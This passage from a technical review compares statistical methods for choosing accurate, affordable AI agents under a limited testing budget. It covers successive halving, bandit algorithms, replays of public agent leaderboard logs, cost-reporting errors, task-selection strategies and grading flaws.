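The tests compared older language models with different prompts and settings on accuracy and speed, using recorded answers and a limited budget of tokens. On a subset of 14 configurations, CoPSI's chance of getting any part of the Pareto set wrong was 0.4% on GSM8K, compared with 2.6% for equal allocation. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the figures were 14.8% and 27.0%. A version that ignored differences in token use did almost as well as CoPSI, with error rates of 0.6% on GSM8K and 16.4% on PIQA, probably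 because the configurations needed similar numbers of tokens to test.

Those results took the equivalent of 5,000 runs per configuration, which would be infeasible for most agents. Finding the exact Pareto set is hard because every configuration near the boundary needs a precise score on every measure. An evaluator who will deploy only one agent could save runs by first deciding roughly how much speed is worth, then ignoring the parts of the set that are clearly unsuitable.

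### Minimum requirements

A safety requirement usually works better as a constraint than as something to trade off against accuracy. The best agent is then the most accurate one that meets the requirement. An evaluator can make three kinds of mistake: wrongly failing the best agent, choosing a less accurate agent that also meets the requirement, and passing an agent that doesn't meet it.

Mukherjee and Moharir (2026), in *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits*, adapt successive rejects to find the candidate with the highest average score among those whose individual scores all exceed a threshold. At the end of each round, their method drops candidates that currently fail this requirement, starting with the one that has the lowest single score. If all of them pass, it drops the one with the lowest average.

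In the experiments, the method spent 56% of the budget measuring all the scores equally and 24% on scores close to the threshold. It reserved the remaining 20% for retesting scores that had fallen below the threshold, so that the best candidate wouldn't fail through bad luck. In one simulation, nine candidates averaged 0.74 but each had one score of 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.50, while the only qualifying candidate averaged 0.70. The method did much better there than ordinary successive rejects with the same dropping rule. When every candidate easily qualified, ordinary successive rejects did slightly better because it didn't spend runs on checking the threshold.

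Safety and performance often need different tests, and then the evaluator must also decide which test to buy. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, give a fixed-confidence method based on LUCB that can rule out each candidate on whichever ground is easier to prove. The table shows how many tests two simpler plans needed compared with theirs, averaged over ten simulations:

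| Candidates | Check requirements first | Find the best performer first |
|---|---|---|
| The better performers all fail a requirement | 0.58 times as many | 3.09 times |
| All meet the requirements | 3.13 times | 0.84 times |
| A mixture | 4.00 times | 3.47 times |

Either simple plan can be the best if the evaluator knows what kind of candidates to expect, but the wrong one takes about three times as many tests. For AI agents, a sensible compromise would be a small safety test for every agent and a larger one for the leading ones. Suppose an agent may take a harmful action in at most 1% of runs. An agent that does so in 10% of runs will average five incidents in 50 runs, which is enough to rule it out. But an agent with a rate of 2% has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without an incident. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs with no incidents, so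 it makes sense to test only the agents that could still win this thoroughly.

These methods check whether the final choice is safe, but a test on a live system can itself do harm. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) requires every test to be safe as well. Its example is finding the best drug for a patient.

None of these studies applies a safety requirement to AI agents. Mukherjee and Moharir used simulated data and film ratings, and Cai and Kandasamy used simulated data and figures from an arthritis drug trial. Xue and colleagues tested language models, but only for accuracy and speed.

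## Tests on recorded runs of AI agents

Researchers have so far tested most of the methods on language models, games or simulated data. With public logs of agent runs, they can now test a selection method on real agents' recorded results without paying for new runs. Srinivasan and Menzies did this with 58,197 records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each covering one agent's attempt at one task. They dropped four of the eleven benchmarks because the results or token counts were incomplete, and kept only the tasks that the remaining agents had in common. This left 20,633 results from 262 agents on seven benchmarks. A few of the 262 are repeat evaluations of the same agent.

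### What a higher price buys

Each step along the Pareto frontier for accuracy and price leads to an agent that scores higher and costs more. Srinivasan and Menzies checked every step with McNemar's test, adjusted for the number of comparisons. On 27 of the 35 steps, there wasn't enough evidence that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks | Pairs of agents unresolved | Frontier steps unresolved |
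|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 | 48 | 40% | 3 of 4 |
| USACO | 15 | 307 | 22% | 0 of 4 |
| SciCode | 38 | 65 | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| CORE-Bench | 61 | 45 | 68% | 7 of 8 |
| GAIA | 35 | 165 | 32% | 7 of 9 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 47 | 50 | 80% | 6 of 6 |
| AssistantBench | 32 | 33 | 100% | 2 of 2 |

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the leader cost $170.78 for the 48 tasks and solved seven more of them than an agent that cost $34.16. That lead isn't significant if the cheaper agent solved two or more tasks that the leader failed. The leader is still more likely to be the better agent, but it costs about $19.50 more for each additional task solved. If the recorded scores were exact, a buyer who values a solved task at $20 would be almost indifferent between the two.

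The agents in an unresolved pair may still differ in accuracy. On this benchmark, only 4.8% of pairs had a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy that lay entirely within ±10 percentage points.

### Replaying the choice on a budget

In the replay, a selection method has a fixed dollar budget. It buys results one at a time, paying what each original run cost, and then recommends the agent with the highest estimated accuracy among those that seem cheap enough to deploy. Srinivasan and Menzies set three price limits for deployment, which admitted the cheapest quarter of the agents, the cheapest half, or all of them.

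The main measure of success is lenient. A choice counts as correct if the agent actually meets the price limit and its accuracy is not statistically distinguishable from that of the best agent within the limit. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, five agents count as correct at a limit of $170.78. The target score was 0.80, which means choosing correctly 80% of the time, averaged over the price limits.

The tests adapted successive halving to unequal costs by giving each surviving agent the same number of dollars per round instead of the same number of runs. The simplest alternative ran every agent on randomly chosen tasks. The mid-range method spent a tenth of its budget on randomly chosen results to estimate each task's pass rate, then favored tasks with estimated rates of 30–70%, the range used in Ndzomga's filter.

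A fourth method, D2H ("distance to heaven"), measures how far each agent is from an ideal one with the highest accuracy and the lowest cost. It runs every agent on two tasks, then gives each a priority of w/√(runs so far + 1), where w is 1 for the agents closest to the ideal and 0.15 for the others. With 34 agents, five get the higher weight. Even after 47 of the 48 tasks, an agent in this group has a higher priority than an agent outside it with two runs, so the others get no more runs until the five are finished or one of them drops out of the group.

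The table shows how much each method had to spend to reach the target:

| Benchmark | Successive halving | Random tasks | Mid-range tasks | D2H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | $354 | $756 | $655 | $379 |
| USACO | $73 | $73 | $83 | $174 |
| SciCode | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| CORE-Bench | $744 | $1,292 | $1,529 | $932 |
| GAIA | $1,172 | not reached | $4,175 | $1,214 |
| TAU-bench Airline | $156 | $235 | $219 | $161 |
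| AssistantBench | $82 | $201 | $159 | $140 |

On SWE-bench, choosing tasks at random reached the target for 14% of the $5,400 cost of the full table. Much of the saving therefore comes from accepting any agent that is statistically tied with the best. Successive halving cost 53% less than random selection. Its lead over D2H is small and may be due to chance.

The SciCode and AssistantBench results show little about how well a method finds accurate agents. No two agents on either benchmark are statistically distinguishable in accuracy, so every agent within the price limit counts as correct, and the score measures only how well a method estimates costs.

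Successive halving did less well at finding the single best agent. With a quarter of the full budget, its success rate was 60.5% on SWE-bench and about 58% on CORE-Bench and TAU-bench Airline. It succeeded 91% of the time on USACO, which has over six times as many tasks as any of those three.

Equal spending gives expensive agents few runs in the early rounds. If the method divides $354 equally among six rounds, each of the 34 agents gets about $1.74 in the first round. The $34.16 agent costs $0.71 per task, so it reaches this amount during its third run. The leader costs $3.56 per task and gets only one run, and a failure on that run would probably eliminate it. Even with a quarter of the full budget, the leader would get only two runs in the first round.

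### Unknown costs and more complicated rules

These results assume that the cost of each run is known in advance, which is unrealistic for agents. Srinivasan and Menzies repeated the replay, revealing each cost only after the run, and counted a missing recommendation as a failure. Successive halving was then the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks. Choosing random tasks was cheapest on USACO, choosing mid-range tasks on SciCode, and D2H on GAIA. With a 10% budget on SWE-bench, successive halving overspent every time, but only by $3.04 on average out of about $540.

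Making the rules more complicated usually didn't help. One variant of D2H took the cost of each run into account and favored tasks that some agents had solved and others had failed. With a quarter of the full budget, its score was lower than that of the ordinary version on all three programming benchmarks reported:

| Benchmark | D2H | With cost weights and mixed-outcome tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.968 | 0.925 |
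| USACO | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| CORE-Bench | 0.838 | 0.769 |

Preferring tasks with mixed outcomes resembles the disagreement-based rules that did well on language models. This test doesn't show that such rules fail for agents, because it changed two things at once and combined them in one particular way. With only 48 tasks and a few results on each, a mixed outcome may also reflect which agents happened to run on the task.

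Stopping early saved money but led to worse choices of agent. On SWE-bench, one rule stopped testing once another result seemed unlikely to change any agent's estimated accuracy by much. This saved 16.1% of the allowed budget, but the score fell from 0.756 to 0.614.

### Wrong prices and unrepresentative tasks

An evaluator who wants an affordable agent also needs accurate cost figures, and some published ones are far off. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs of 333 agent evaluations from token logs. The median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00, but the largest was 11.7. In that case the leaderboard listed $489.29 for an evaluation that should have cost $41.76, apparently because the logs counted cached text twice. The published costs of sixteen evaluations with OpenAI's o3 were five times too high because they were based on the model's old prices.

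Choosing tasks by difficulty can also distort the estimated cost of an agent. On SWE-bench, using only tasks with true pass rates between 30% and 70% underestimated the cost of the full benchmark by 20.4%. These mid-range tasks cost $2.59 per run on average, compared with $4.38 for tasks that fewer than 30% of agents solved.

The practical version of the mid-range method underestimated costs by only 2.7%, because it estimates pass rates from a random sample and so sometimes runs tasks outside the range. An evaluator who selects tasks of medium difficulty can avoid most of the error by estimating costs from a separate random sample. On SWE-bench, this brought the estimate within 1% of the true cost.

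### Choosing tasks from their descriptions

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways to choose tasks before running any agents, when no past results are available. It used ten agent benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents on each, and measured how accurately the selected tasks estimated each agent's full score and how many of the agent's failures they revealed. It didn't test whether the selected tasks would identify the best agent.

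For estimating scores, the best method overall was category partition, borrowed from software testing. It groups tasks by features such as code repository, length and whether the description contains an error message, then takes tasks from each group in turn. The table shows the median error in percentage points when agents ran on a fifth of the tasks:

| Benchmark | Random tasks | Category partition | Past pass rates nearest 50% |
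|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9.3 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Online Mind2Web | 4.8 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| USACO | 4.2 | 13.8 | 12.3 |

Category partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but its poor result on USACO suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on luck. It always picks the same tasks from a given benchmark, so if those tasks happen to be easier than average, its estimates for nearly all the agents will be too high. The significance test of Asgari and colleagues treats 298 agent-benchmark pairs as independent, although they share only ten sets of tasks.

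An error shared by all the agents doesn't change their order, so tasks of medium difficulty may still be useful for choosing an agent despite the large errors in the last column.

Asking a language model to judge each task's difficulty worked best for finding failures. On SWE-bench Verified, the 100 tasks the model rated hardest revealed a median of 53 failures per agent, compared with 27.4 for random tasks. But they cost $80 to run instead of $45, so the number of failures found per dollar was almost the same.

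Using difficulty ratings to pick hard tasks might help in choosing between agents on an easy benchmark but hurt on a hard one. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent solves about 73% of random tasks and 47% of those rated hardest, so the hardest tasks leave more room for two agents to disagree. On SWE-Bench Pro, picking tasks with the best rating method lowers the typical success rate from 27% to 6%, and two agents that each solve 6% of the tasks can disagree on at most 12% of them.

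### Choosing a team of models

Hua and colleagues tested the choice of agent directly. Besides UCB-E and its version with predictions, their AgentOpt package includes eight other search methods. The table shows what UCB-E cost when it used 20% of the possible runs, averaged over 50 repetitions:

| Task | Candidates | Cost of all runs | Cost with UCB-E | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | $4.71 | $1.79 | 62% |
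| BFCL | 9 | $84.80 | $26.14 | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 81 | $51.90 | $12.49 | 76% |
| MathQA | 81 | $123.87 | $35.18 | 72% |

The chosen candidates were within one percentage point of the best on all four tasks. UCB-E saved less than 80% of the money because it tested the leading candidates most, and these were often expensive. On BFCL, half of the possible runs cost 86% as much as all of them. Three models tied for first place on this task at 70% accuracy. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 on every query cost $60.13, compared with $1.90 for Qwen3 Next. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would therefore spend most of the budget on a model that is no more accurate than a much cheaper one.

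Random search did nearly as well as UCB-E on the larger tasks. It tested about a quarter of the 81 combinations on every query and picked the best. It reached 72.3% for $13.37 on HotpotQA, compared with 73.5% for $12.49 with UCB-E, and 98.2% for $31.77 on MathQA, compared with 98.4% for $35.18. Nine of the MathQA combinations use Claude Opus 4.6 to answer the questions, and all nine score about 96% or more, so a random quarter will usually include one of them. Random search did worse on GPQA Diamond, where it tried only three of the nine models and averaged 68.6%, compared with 73.9% for UCB-E.

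Hua and colleagues also asked a strong language model to recommend a combination from descriptions of the candidates. This method found the best model on GPQA Diamond, but its recommendations averaged only 34.1% on HotpotQA, where a weak planner combined with a strong solver scored 74.3%. Such recommendations could help add candidates to the list, but the evaluator would still need to test them.

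### Candidates that differ only slightly

Developers increasingly let a language model rewrite an agent's scaffold many times and keep the best version. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, recorded 24 such searches, each with 80 proposed scaffolds and 300 tasks. In the replay, the first ten scaffolds ran on every task and each later one on only 60. The researchers then checked how often the estimated scores correctly ordered two scaffolds whose full scores were within three points of each other:

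| Tasks for each later scaffold | Close pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| The same informative tasks | 73.2% |
| Different informative tasks | 67.4% |
| The same random tasks | 64.9% |
| Different random tasks | 62.6% |

The informative tasks were those on which earlier scaffolds had mixed results. In all four rows, a statistical model similar to the difficulty models for language models puts the scores on a common scale. Plain averages on the same informative tasks gave 69.8%.

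Sharing random tasks improved the ordering by only 2.3 points, and choosing informative tasks to share added another 8.3. The 5.8-point difference between the first two rows overstates the benefit of sharing, because the scaffolds with different tasks drew them from the 120 most informative, a less selective group than the shared tasks. Luo and colleagues used shared tasks during the search and successive halving at the end. In most of their tests, this found a better scaffold on average than running every version on every task, with about half as many runs, though each test had only three repetitions.

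Choosing the best candidate can be nearly impossible with only one run of each. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 100 alternative "skills", pages of instructions that an agent reads before it starts work. They ran an agent with each skill at least eight times on each of 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench. They gave each selection rule only the first run, or in some cases the first two, and used the remaining runs to measure how good its choice was.

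Choosing the skill whose first run succeeded identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the full record of the run did no better, at 45% to 49%. Much of this is expected when each skill is judged on one run. If one skill has a 55% chance of success on a task and another has 45%, they get the same result about half the time, and choosing on one run each picks the better skill only 55% of the time. The remaining runs were also too few to measure each skill precisely, which moves any rule's measured accuracy towards 50%.

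It is unclear how much better the best skills really were. In a separate set of 100 skills, each run 160 times over ten tasks, the best skill scored 57.5%, which was 8.3 points above the average of 49.2%. If all the skills were equally good, chance alone could put the best one up to 10 points above the average, or a few points less if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. There is better evidence that different skills help on different tasks. Choosing the best skill separately for each task gave an estimated improvement 3.4 points larger than chance would produce.

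Repeated runs did help in a further experiment, in which a language model revised a skill over several rounds. Using 16 runs per task instead of one to decide whether to keep a revision raised the average final score from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best final score from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single runs, later revisions often couldn't beat a lucky early score. Each decision took 16 times as many runs, so it would make sense to reserve the extra runs for revisions that have already done well.

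### What a replay leaves out

A replay usually returns the same recorded result every time a method requests it, so it leaves out the variation between an agent's runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that one of their coding agents would solve 52.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For the 37% of tasks that the agent would solve in some attempts but not others, a table with one result per task records only one of the two possible outcomes.

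That agent's score on all 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. On 48 tasks, it would be about 4.8 points. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports standard deviations from 4.5 points on a customer-service test to 20.8 on PinchBench, based on four or five evaluations of the same starting agent per benchmark. If a table contains several runs of each task, a replay can include some of this randomness by drawing one of them each time, as Conn did with four recorded runs.

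The recorded leader may not be the best agent for future work. For the two agents with success rates of 62% and 58%, the better one is ahead after 50 shared tasks only about 81% of the time. A method that always picked the recorded leader would therefore choose the worse agent almost one time in five. For the same reason, failing to pick the recorded leader may do less harm than it seems.

Replays also make scores from partial testing look more precise than they are, because the tasks a method has run are part of the full recorded score used to check its choice. If an agent has run on a random 24 of 48 tasks, the variance of its average around the full recorded score is only about half the variance around its success rate on new tasks. The replays of Srinivasan and Menzies and of Luo and colleagues both have this overlap. A stricter test would choose the agent using half the tasks and score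 it on the other half, although few agent benchmarks are large enough for this.

Grading errors can determine which candidate a replay counts as best. Zeng and colleagues found that the original grader for SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, treated every formula as an empty cell. Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions raised its score from 35.3% to 75.2%, mainly by getting it to write values instead of formulas. With a corrected grader, the agent scored 69.4% without that sentence. Under the original grades, any selection method would choose the agent with the extra sentence with high confidence, and a replay would count that choice as correct.

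The mix of agents also affects the savings. Public tables include old and weak models that a buyer might never consider, and successive halving saves money by eliminating them quickly. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 60% of agent pairs are far enough apart to distinguish with 48 tasks. Among five strong, shortlisted agents, fewer pairs would be that easy to distinguish, and the savings would probably be smaller. Srinivasan and Menzies also developed and compared all their methods on the same records, which may favor methods that suit those agents.

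Live tests could settle some of these questions, but they are expensive. If one method picks the best agent 80% of the time and another 60%, detecting the difference with the usual 80% power takes about 80 independent evaluations with each method. At $354 per evaluation, that would cost about $28,000 per method, plus the cost of the extra runs needed to establish which agent is best.
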